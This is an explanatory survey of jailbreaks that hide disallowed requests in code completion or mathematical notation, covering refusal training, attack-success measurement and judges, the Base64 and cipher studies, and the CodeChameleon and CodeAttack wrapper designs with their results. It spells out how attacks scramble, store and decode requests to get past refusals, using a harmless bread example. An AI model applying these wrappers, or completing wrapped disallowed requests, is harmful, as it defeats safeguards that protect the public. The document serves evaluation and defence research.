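# Jailbreaks that wrap disallowed requests in code completion or mathematical notation

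## Refusals, wrappers and how attack success is measured

In a code or mathematical jailbreak, an attacker takes a request that a large language model would refuse in plain English and rewrites it as an unfinished program or a symbolic mathematics problem for the model to complete or solve. If the attack works, the finished program or solution contains the answer the model would otherwise have withheld. Some early studies reported that models better at programming were more vulnerable to these attacks, which would be a problem for companies that sell their models largely on programming skill. Evaluating that finding requires understanding how models learn to refuse and especially how researchers count a successful attack.

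### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a developer splits a very large collection of documents into short pieces called tokens and adjusts a language model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting each token from the ones before it. The documents include ordinary prose, program code from public repositories, and mathematics from textbooks, papers and forums. Predicting the next line of a program requires some understanding of what the program does, so the model learns programming and mathematical notation along with English, but this stage does not teach it to refuse requests.

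After pretraining, safety training teaches the model to refuse disallowed requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In a similar method, another AI model compares the answers. Such training often gives the model what *HarmBench* calls a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Many developers also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Pretraining covers almost every format in which people write, while safety training covers a much smaller sample. Researchers proposed this gap in 2023 as one of two explanations for jailbreaks.

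A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define it as a search problem. Given a harmful goal *G*, the attacker looks for a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(LLM(*P*), *G*) = True.

LLM(*P*) is the model's response to the prompt *P*, and the judge is the person or model that decides whether the response counts as a harmful answer to *G*. The definition allows *P* to be any sequence of tokens, so it doesn't have to look like a request.

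### One request in three forms

A wrapper exploits that freedom. It is the code or mathematics in which an attacker restates a request so that it looks like an ordinary technical task. A harmless request is enough to show the parts:

> List the steps for baking bread.

The code version relies on a few programming terms. Code completion is the job of continuing a partly written program, and programmers give it to language models all day long. A function is a named block of code that does one task; a function stub has the name and perhaps some opening lines, but the rest of the body is missing. A variable assignment stores a value under a name. A code wrapper stores the request in a program and asks the model to complete the program, as in this fragment:

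```python
def bread_steps():
    words = ["steps", "for", "baking", "bread"]
    steps = []
    ...
```

The second line assigns the request to a variable as a list of separate words. The third creates an empty list, and the stub ends there. To complete the function sensibly, the model has to work out the request from the words and fill the empty list with mixing, kneading, proving and baking. It then outputs the recipe as program data, although nobody has asked for it in a sentence.

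A mathematical wrapper restates the request as a problem in set theory, algebra, logic or a similar formalism. A set is a collection of things, and the sign ⊂ means that one set lies inside another:

> Let *K* be the set of actions possible in a kitchen, and let *D* ⊂ *K* contain those performed on flour, water, yeast or dough. Find an ordered sequence *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *dₙ* in *D* after which …

Here "list" has become "find", and "steps" has become an ordered sequence. The definitions of the two sets now contain the subject of the request. A solution written out in words is a list of steps again.

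Wrapping a disallowed request in code or mathematical notation works only if the model comprehends it, meaning that it works out what the request asks for. A model that fails to do this won't produce the disallowed content, regardless of its safety training. This is one reason to suspect that more capable models are more vulnerable to these jailbreaks, but it doesn't prove that they are.

A short script can wrap a request by splitting it into words and putting them into a fixed template, but turning a sentence into coherent set theory requires rewriting it. Researchers often use a second language model, called a helper model, to do this. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) describes an attack in three stages, which are encoding the request, submitting it to the target model and evaluating the response. The attacker has only the access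 of an ordinary paying developer and does not change the target's weights, standing instructions or filters.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test requests that a judge counts as answered harmfully. If a researcher wraps 50 requests, sends each one once, and the judge marks 30 answers as harmful, the ASR is 60%. The model might have answered some of those requests without the wrapper, so the researcher also sends the same 50 in plain language to measure the unwrapped baseline. If the judge marks 5 of those answers as harmful, the baseline is 10%, and the wrapper has added 50 percentage points.

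Baselines differ a good deal between models. Zhang and colleagues measured an average baseline of 10.0% across eight models on requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The baselines ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5 to 22.0% for Vicuna-13B, an older open model that had no explicit safety training.

A fair baseline also needs as many tries as the attack gets. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can refuse a request nine times and answer it on the tenth. Many papers count a request as a success if any one of several attempts gets through. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

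1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%, even though the attack itself has not improved.

Counting only the best of many attempts has distorted published comparisons of jailbreaks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2023 paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 chat model and 31% for a rival. The paper's own method was given 392 answers per request and scored a success if the best one passed, while the rival was given one answer. The 2026 paper also tested unmodified requests on another Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and found an ASR of 83%. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88%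 for the best of them on that model. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the best jailbreak did little better than repeating the plain request.

### Where the requests come from

Three test sets recur in this literature. AdvBench, from 2023, has 520 harmful instructions that a language model wrote. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 110 involve an image and 400 are text. The text behaviours include 200 standard requests, 100 about copyrighted material and 100 that come with a background passage. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours and pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic, which exposes models and defences that refuse anything near a sensitive subject.

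The test sets overlap, since Chao and colleagues took 18% of JailbreakBench's harmful behaviours from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. They wrote the remaining 55% themselves. Studies may also use only some of the requests in a test set. Nguyen and colleagues ran 50 from AdvBench, and Zhang and colleagues report results on 159 from HarmBench.

The quality of the requests is also uneven. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 instructions ask how to make a bomb in much the same way, so a single weakness can count against a model 24 times. In a different set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Plain-language baselines on that set ranged from 31% to 52%, and not all of that should be attributed to failures by the models.

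### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The simplest judge is a keyword match, which searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Other studies train a classifier or give a general language model written instructions to grade answers. Human judgement is the reference for all of these methods, but people are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts who labelled the same 700 answers agreed on 93.43% of them. Their agreement with three language-model judges ranged from 88.54% to 97.14%, so a good model judge agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does.

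Keyword matching is much less accurate at judging attack success than the language models Llama-3-70B and GPT-4. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples, 100 of them deliberately benign. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, GPT-4 90.3% and the keyword rules 56.0%. The keyword rules also flagged 64.2% of the harmless answers as successful attacks, while Llama Guard, a specialised safety classifier, missed 60.9% of the harmful ones.

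### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Even with a better list of phrases, keyword matching can count a useless answer as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a paper that claimed a 43% ASR against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 did respond, but its full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Similarly, a model might complete the bread function by filling the list with "step 1", "step 2" and "step 3". A keyword judge would record a success because the model didn't refuse, even though the list doesn't explain how to bake bread.

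Their alternative, StrongREJECT, combines 313 vetted requests with a judge that scores how useful an answer is. A language model first decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not). It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

If an answer is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, and the answer scores their average, 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer with the lowest rating on both measures.

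To check the method, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.484 on average. The StrongREJECT scoring instructions overstated it by 0.012, and HarmBench's trained classifier by 0.013.

They also suggested that the gap exists because jailbreaks that get past a refusal tend to make the model worse at the task. To test ability separately from refusal, they ran 37 jailbreak methods on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and used the same methods on GPT-4o with harmless multiple-choice questions. In both experiments, the methods best at avoiding refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers.

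Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made it easier to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken. They got Llama 3.1 models to refuse ordinary mathematics questions, applied jailbreaks, and checked the answers against the known solutions. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% under some attacks and hardly at all under others, even among attacks that got past the refusal almost every time.

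The loss is much smaller for recent models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of which hid the request in a cipher, on five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average; Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because the stronger models could read ciphers that the weaker one could not. The 2024 finding that jailbroken answers are usually poor therefore cannot safely be assumed to hold for the strongest models of 2026.

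Empty answers were a serious problem for the models in the early wrapper studies, though. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used a collection of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of jailbreak, two of them code wrappers. The collection leaves out explicit refusals, but human labellers still counted only 73 answers, about 22%, as successful. This suggests how much a judge that looks only for refusals can overcount, although the figure covers all eight attacks and not just the code wrappers.

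### Why two papers' figures do not compare

The choice of judge can sharply change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models. Translation into rarely used languages ranked first by keyword match, with an ASR of 96.0%, but last when a language model applied StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, with 2.7%. They read the 50 answers chosen for one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Results can also differ between language-model judges. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn jailbreaks, the ASRs from two such judges differed by about 30% for the same models. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length at which answers are cut off could shift a keyword-based ASR by up to 30%.

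Comparisons between models can mislead even when a study uses the same judge throughout, because the judge can make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%. Code wrappers seem especially prone to this problem, since some models will answer in prose and others inside a program, and a judge may well classify one more accurately than the other. Running every model on the same requests, with the same judge and number of tries, avoids most of the other pitfalls, but researchers still need to check the judge separately on each model.

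## 2023: why a format the model knows can escape its safety training

The code wrappers of 2024 build on an observation about ordinary instructions. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* that the better a language model follows instructions, the more it behaves like a computer running a program. A few months later, other researchers proposed a more general explanation for why unusual formats get past refusals.

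### Instructions that work like a program

Kang and colleagues pointed to four abilities that language models share with programs: joining pieces of text, assigning them to variables, carrying out steps in order, and branching, or choosing the next step according to a condition. Variable assignment matters most for the later wrappers because it lets a prompt convey a request without stating it. A prompt might set *a* to "List the steps for" and *b* to "baking bread", then ask for an answer to *a* + *b*. The model has to keep track of both values, join them and treat the result as an instruction. ChatGPT did this in the paper's harmless demonstration, a request for a Twitter thread on inflation.

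The researchers then adapted three attacks from computer security. One misspelled sensitive words, another split the request between variables, and the third built up a fictional scenario over several prompts. They wrote 25 test scenarios covering hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. An attack counted as successful if it got past OpenAI's input and output filters and the model gave a useful answer.

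Misspelling and fiction succeeded every time, and splitting failed in only one scenario, which involved phishing. However, 13 of the 25 requests, including every scam and product promotion, had already got through without an attack, so only the other 12 tested the methods. Splitting succeeded on 11 of those, but its template also included some role play, so these successes can't be credited to the variables alone.

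The paper breaks these results down by type of content, not by model, so it doesn't show that stronger models were easier to jailbreak. It does compare how convincing the scam emails from five models were, which human raters scored from 1 to 5. ChatGPT averaged 4.42 and the original GPT-3 averaged 1.66. The scores suggest that a successful jailbreak of a stronger model is more useful to a criminal, but they don't measure how often each model refused, because the researchers had adjusted the prompts so that every model would write something.

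Kang and colleagues hypothesized that their attacks worked because the models resemble programs. They also argued that input filters have a built-in limit, since nobody can predict what a sufficiently complex program will do without running it. This is true of programs in general, but the result of joining two strings is easy to predict, and a filter could join them before checking the prompt.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

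Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, looked for the cause in how developers train models, and proposed two failure modes.

Competing objectives is a failure in which an instruction makes the model's training to comply conflict with its training to refuse. In one such attack, the prompt told the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. Developers train models to follow harmless instructions like that, and in pretraining text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests under this attack, compared with 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!"

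Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, this was roughly

(reward for answers people prefer) − β × (drift from the base model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where β and γ set the weights. Refusing harmful requests earns credit only in the first term, so training can trade it off against the other two. A larger model trained in the same way would face the same trade-off.

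Mismatched generalization is a failure in which a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. Wei and colleagues attribute it to safety training being narrower than pretraining.

### The Base64 experiment

Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few other characters. It turns "bread" into `YnJlYWQ=`. They reasoned that large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but that safety training probably contains no requests written in it.

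The researchers tested 30 methods, including sending the request unmodified, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear. They didn't score quality, so some of the harmful answers may have been little use. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
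|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Base64 request, Base64 answer | 3 | 34 | 38 |
| Base64 request, ordinary answer | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Plain request, Base64 answer | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Sensitive words split between variables | 9 | 34 | 59 |
| Popular role-play prompt | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Base64 combined with four other techniques | 3 | 94 | 81 |

Encoding requests in Base64 got past the safety training of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, but mostly when the answer was in Base64 too. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and Claude 97%, so an unfamiliar input format cannot explain the whole effect. Wei and colleagues suggest that the opening words of an answer help determine whether the model goes on to refuse, and that encoding the answer interferes with this. The result is relevant to code wrappers, which usually ask for the answer inside a program.

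A refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the encoded request. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four small open models harmful and harmless requests with letters replaced by look-alike characters. The models refused 91% to 99% of the harmful requests, but they also refused 30% to 99% of the harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of each, so a test with only harmful requests would have made it look the safest of the four.

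Wei and colleagues included a harmless control, a single question whose answer was "unicorn". Claude answered it correctly when only the question was in Base64, which is some evidence against blanket refusal. It got the question wrong when the answer also had to be in Base64, yet it gave harmful answers to 38% of the requests in that setting, so one question is too crude a test of comprehension.

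### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to one of the 32 Base64 requests, no more than in plain English. 91% of its answers were unclear rather than refusals, and it also failed the harmless control. Wei and colleagues concluded that the model could not read Base64 well enough to be jailbroken by it, and that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough.

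The pattern reversed for role play, where the weaker model, GPT-3.5, was more vulnerable. One popular prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% of those to GPT-4, and another worked on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5 and none to GPT-4. Across all 30 methods, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4 for 17 and against GPT-3.5 for 10, with three ties. Seven of the 17 involved Base64, so the tally depends heavily on which attacks the researchers included. On each of the three models, each of the 32 requests succeeded with at least one method.

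Splitting sensitive words between variables is the method in the table closest to a code wrapper, and GPT-4 was more vulnerable to it than GPT-3.5. It is harder to tell here whether GPT-3.5 understood the requests, because it gave unclear answers to 38% of them but refused 53% and passed the harmless control. The rest of each request stayed in plain English, so GPT-3.5 may have refused because of that text.

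From these results, Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger won't fix mismatched generalization and could make it worse if developers don't extend safety training to match the models' new skills. Each new skill gives an attacker another format to try, and skills can be combined. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but they thought a successor might. They called the remedy "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64, for example, can't recognise a harmful request written in it. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports that two open safety filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, blocked none of 100 harmful prompts in Base64.

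GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to disallowed requests, so its safety training had evidently changed too. Later work on open models supports the idea that a model needs a minimum level of skill to be vulnerable, but doesn't show risk rising steadily above that level. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 at all, but two larger Qwen2.5 models could. About 21% of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers passed the study's threshold for harm, compared with 18% for the 32-billion-parameter model, a difference within the margin of error.

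### What ciphers showed about stronger models

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, found a larger gap between the same two generations of model. With requests written as numerical character codes (ASCII), GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 72.1% of the time across 11 topics and GPT-3.5 23.7%. Much of this gap seems to come from GPT-3.5's weaker comprehension. On crime-related requests, the rates were 68.3% for GPT-4 and 37.2% for GPT-3.5, but human checkers found that all of GPT-4's sampled replies made sense and only 48% of GPT-3.5's did. If all the unsafe replies were intelligible, about 78% of GPT-3.5's intelligible replies were unsafe, a higher share than GPT-4's. This estimate is rough because the 37.2% and 48% figures come from different samples.

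The same study shows that a model can read a cipher and still answer safely. Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96% of the ASCII requests on crime, and none were unsafe. The prompts also contained worked examples of unsafe answers. Replacing these with harmless examples reduced GPT-4's unsafe rate on the crime requests from 68.3% to 2.0%, so for ASCII, at least, the unsafe examples mattered much more than the cipher alone.

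### Which failure a code wrapper should trigger

The 2023 experiments showed that some models refused requests in plain English but answered them in an unusual format, and that a weaker model sometimes failed to understand the format. Why training left this gap was still a conjecture. Wei and colleagues acknowledged having only "indirect confirmation" of their two hypotheses, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' training data or internal workings. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two hypotheses together as a "prominent hypothesis", and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) based its attacks on one of them, mismatched generalization.

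On this account, a code wrapper should work mainly through mismatched generalization. Pretraining includes a great deal of program code, while the examples that teach refusal are probably mostly requests in ordinary sentences. The bread function from the previous section contains only a name, a list of words and an empty list to fill, with no request in sentence form. Code is a less extreme case than Base64 because it is a common use, which gives developers good reason to include it in later training. The gap would therefore have to be narrower, limited to requests for ordinary prose content written as programs.

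Competing objectives probably also plays a part. Models learn to follow harmless instructions such as "Complete this function", and a refusal is an unlikely continuation of a half-written function. The closest test in *Jailbroken* asked models to continue a partly written JSON data file. GPT-4 gave harmful answers in 53% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6% and Claude v1.3 in none. Wei and colleagues grouped this attack with those that dictate the style or opening of an answer, which they attributed to competing objectives.

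The two explanations suggest different remedies. If mismatched generalization is the cause, adding wrapped requests to safety training should reduce the problem. If competing objectives are the cause, a model might recognise the request and complete the program anyway, so adding those examples might not be enough. None of the three 2023 papers tested an unfinished function like the bread example, so the question was still open when CodeChameleon and CodeAttack appeared in early 2024.

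## Early 2024: requests turned into programs to complete

Two research groups published code wrappers in early 2024. CodeChameleon, released in February by a group at Fudan University, shuffles the words of a request and gives the model a function for putting them back in order. CodeAttack, released in March by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities, stores the request in a data structure that the model has to unpack. Both papers reported average attack success rates of nearly 80%. The groups also varied their wrappers one part at a time, which gives some evidence about why code gets past safety training.

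### How CodeChameleon disguises a request

Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) hypothesized in *CodeChameleon* that a safety-trained model first checks whether a request has a harmful purpose, then answers according to the result. A jailbreak would therefore have to make the request unfamiliar enough to pass the check but clear enough for the model to carry out. Models often can't understand requests written in cipher, so Lv and colleagues wanted an encoding that came with instructions for decoding it.

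They call their method encryption, although it keeps nothing secret. Four short Python functions each rearrange the words of a request according to a different rule. Applied to "List the steps for baking bread", the rules give:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse order | bread baking for steps the List |
| Word length | the, for, List, steps, bread, baking (each with its original position) |
| Odd positions, then even | List steps baking the for bread |
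| Binary tree | "steps" at the top, earlier words on one branch and later words on the other |

The attacker rearranges the words of the request, then sends the scrambled version with a function that decodes it. Nothing runs the function, so the model has to predict its output by reading the code, much as a person might follow written instructions for unscrambling a sentence.

The prompt also contains an unfinished class, a part of a program that groups data with the functions that use it, called methods. This class has three methods. The first is complete and recovers the original request. The second should break the task into smaller ones and the third should solve each one, but both are only outlines. For the bread request, the model might fill the second method with mixing, kneading, proving and baking, and the third with quantities and times. Lv and colleagues borrowed this division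 from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

CodeChameleon's prompt surrounds the program with a description of the task in ordinary English, which ends with rules that discourage the model from refusing. Wei and colleagues had tested similar rules in 2023 as an example of competing objectives. CodeChameleon therefore combines both of their failure modes, and its overall ASR doesn't measure the effect of the code alone.

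A later experiment suggests that the rules could matter a great deal. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studied an attack in which a helper model rewrites requests as unfinished classes. Removing the wording against refusals lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 90% to 32%. The attack and target model both differ from those in the 2024 paper, so removing the rules would not necessarily weaken CodeChameleon as much.

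### CodeChameleon's results and how GPT-4 judged them

Lv and colleagues combined three test sets into 820 harmful requests: all 520 from AdvBench, 100 from MaliciousInstruct and 200 from ShadowAlignment. Across seven models, CodeChameleon's ASR averaged 77.5%, ranging from 65.4% for Vicuna-13B to 86.6% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The best of six earlier attacks averaged 48.6%, and the cipher method of Yuan and colleagues averaged 38.3%. Three of the earlier attacks did better than CodeChameleon on both Vicuna models.

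GPT-4 acted as the judge, with instructions to count an attack as successful if the model neither refused nor steered its answer towards something that OpenAI's policies would allow. An answer did not have to be useful to meet these criteria. Three of the researchers checked 100 of the outputs from GPT-4 using the same two criteria and agreed with the judge on 93% of them. Their check shows that GPT-4 applied the definition of success reliably, but it does not test whether the definition was too generous.

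A lenient judge may overcount successes here. Mu compared six judging methods on GPT-4o mini's answers to eight attacks, including CodeChameleon and CodeAttack. One method, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that human labellers rejected about a third of the answers it marked as successful. Methods that divide the judgement into several parts did better. These figures are for all eight attacks combined, not the two code wrappers alone.

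A second test produced a similar average. In *EasyJailbreak*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a common toolkit for 11 jailbreaks and ran them on ten models with AdvBench requests. CodeChameleon had the highest average ASR, 80%, and reached 72% on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge was a newer GPT-4 model with different instructions, which makes it less likely that the original result came from one unusual grading prompt. Several people worked on both papers, though, so the replication was not fully independent. Unlike in the original experiment, the Vicuna models were no less vulnerable than Llama 2 models of the same size.

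### Scrambling, decoding and the code template

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Lv and colleagues tested variations of it on the three Llama 2 chat models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One variation, a text-style prompt, gave its instructions in ordinary English and left out the class. The code-style prompt had a higher attack success rate on every model and in every setting, and the difference was larger on the two smaller models.

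Both prompts discouraged refusals in similar terms, so that wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the code format. The text-style prompt also contained the decoding function in experiments that used one, and it lacked the class's outline of a plan and solution, which may account for some of the advantage.

Lv and colleagues report that Llama 2 was hard to jailbreak when the request was unencrypted, even inside the program. Encrypting the request raised the attack success rate by 24 percentage points in the text-style prompt and by 63 in the code-style prompt. Encryption and the program apparently worked much better together than either did alone.

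Removing the decoding function but keeping the scrambled request reduced the ASR by 39, 47 and 30.5 points on the three models. The models probably could no longer work out what was being asked, so the lower ASR doesn't show that they were more cautious.

With the function included, the models usually recovered the request's meaning. Lv and colleagues compared the recovered requests with the originals. Across the three models and four scrambling rules, only 0% to 14% matched word for word, but GPT-4 judged that 86% to 97% had the same meaning. Small changes in wording are unsurprising because the models were predicting the function's output without running it.

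But comprehension doesn't explain why some scrambling rules worked better than others. The 70-billion-parameter model recovered the meaning of 90% of reversed requests and 88% of those arranged as a tree, yet its ASR was 46.2% for reversed requests and 74.5% for trees. This fits the idea that some forms are harder to recognise as harmful before the model starts to answer. Trees may be harder to recognise because they scatter neighbouring words through nested records, while reversed sentences keep them together, but Lv and colleagues did not test this.

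### Does the model fail to recognise the request?

Lv and colleagues tried to test their two-stage hypothesis more directly. They left the harmful request unscrambled, wrote a positive opening for Llama 2's answer and let the model continue. It gave harmful answers 88% to 99% of the time. They concluded that once a model gets past intent recognition, it will concentrate on answering, even if the request is harmful.

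The supplied opening skipped the point at which a refusal normally begins, so the experiment shows only that a model is unlikely to stop once it has started to comply. It doesn't show that the model failed to notice the harm, since the request was in plain words and nothing prevented the model from recognising its purpose.

CodeChameleon's procedure raises the same doubt. The prompt asks the model to write out the recovered request as part of its response, and the model usually gets the meaning right. It has often restated the disallowed request in nearly ordinary English by the time it completes the class, yet it continues. Failed recognition could explain this only if the model's check for disallowed requests happens mostly before the answer begins and has little effect afterwards.

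Later work on the internals of models makes another explanation plausible. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's request, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

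Zhao and colleagues then changed the activations to check that these patterns affected behaviour. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with harmfulness made the models more likely to answer "Certainly" for a harmless request, while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal even though the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

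Those experiments covered persuasion, prompt templates and optimised strings of text, but no code wrappers. CodeChameleon might work because the model fails to recognise a scrambled request, as Lv and colleagues proposed, or because it recognises the request but does not refuse it.

### The three parts of CodeAttack

In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted to test safety training on inputs that differed more from ordinary language than ciphers did. They argued that a cipher changes how a sentence looks to a person but may leave it recognisable to a language model. They chose code because it is common in pretraining data and looks quite different from the prose people usually use for requests.

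Their wrapper has three parts. The first, input encoding, stores the request in one of three data structures. A string holds the whole sentence as one piece of text. A queue returns items in the order they arrived, so the program adds "List", "the", "steps" and so on, one word at a time. A stack returns the newest item first, so the program adds the words backwards, starting with "bread", to make them come out in the right order.

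The second part, task understanding, is a function meant to turn the stored words back into a sentence. CodeChameleon supplies this decoding function, while CodeAttack leaves the model to write it. The third part, output specification, is an empty structure that the model must fill with the steps of the task. The bread function in the first section is a simplified version of this design. Filling an empty list is routine programming, and Ren and colleagues suggest that such code is unlikely to appear in safety training.

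CodeAttack is a somewhat cleaner test of the code format than CodeChameleon, because the complete Go example in its paper has no rules against refusing. The model has to finish the program by following its comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. These comments describe in English what each part should do, so the wrapper still mixes code and ordinary language.

Ren and colleagues tested all 520 AdvBench requests on eight models, trying each request once with the randomness setting at zero. A script extracted the contents of the completed structure, and GPT-4 judged whether they were harmful. GPT-4's decisions agreed with a majority vote of human evaluators 95% to 98% of the time, based on 50 requests for each of three models. The evaluators counted an attack as successful only if the response directly fulfilled the request, a stricter definition than CodeChameleon's.

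### String, queue and stack

The table gives CodeAttack's ASR for each model and data structure, as percentages.

| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12 | 32 | 81 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| Claude 2 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 88 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| Code Llama 70B | 93 | 93 | 82 |
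| **Average** | **51** | **68** | **78** |

Ren and colleagues concluded that safety training generalises less well as the stored request becomes less like natural language. Average vulnerability rose in the order they expected, from string to queue to stack, but only the two GPT-4 models and Claude 2 became more vulnerable at both steps. GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant became slightly less vulnerable at each step, and both Llama 2 chat models were most vulnerable to the queue.

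Part of the disagreement arises because the weaker models often misunderstood requests in a stack, taking the first word to be the whole task. For the bread request, they would try to carry out "List". The fall from 88% to 54% on Llama 2 7B is therefore poor evidence that the model was safer when the request was in a stack.

The change that had the most effect also varied by model. Storing the words separately, as the queue does, added only 6 points on the June version of GPT-4, whereas reversing them in a stack added another 52. On the Llama 2 chat models, separating the words added at least 50 points. Ren and colleagues ranked the structures by how different they looked from a normal sentence, but they did not measure that difference in any model, and no single ranking fits all eight models.

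The paper claims that CodeAttack gets past the safety training of every model more than 80% of the time. That figure requires choosing the most effective data structure for each model after seeing the results, and even then the published table shows exactly 80% for the June version of GPT-4. With a stack for every model, the attack success rate ranged from 54% to 84%. Where the paper reports a baseline for unwrapped requests, these rates are still far above it. On a set of 50 requests, the November version of GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave no harmful answers to plain text.

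CodeAttack's 78% average with a stack is almost the same as CodeChameleon's 77.5%, but the two studies used different requests, models and judging criteria. When Liang and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 50 AdvBench requests and eight models from 2024 and 2025, CodeChameleon averaged 85% and CodeAttack 28%.

### Comments, functions and programming languages

Ren and colleagues tested individual parts of the program on 50 AdvBench requests, so each request accounts for 2 percentage points of the ASR. They replaced either the unfinished decoding function or the empty output list with an English comment asking for the same thing. In separate tests, they had GPT-4 translate the program into other programming languages. The table shows the ASRs when the request was stored as a string.

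| Version of CodeAttack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (Nov. 2023) | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, all parts as code | 90 | 12 | 92 | 24 |
| Decoding requested in a comment | 94 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Output requested in a comment | 82 | 6 | 42 | 10 |
| C++ | 90 | 16 | 92 | 72 |
| Go | 92 | 40 | 96 | 74 |

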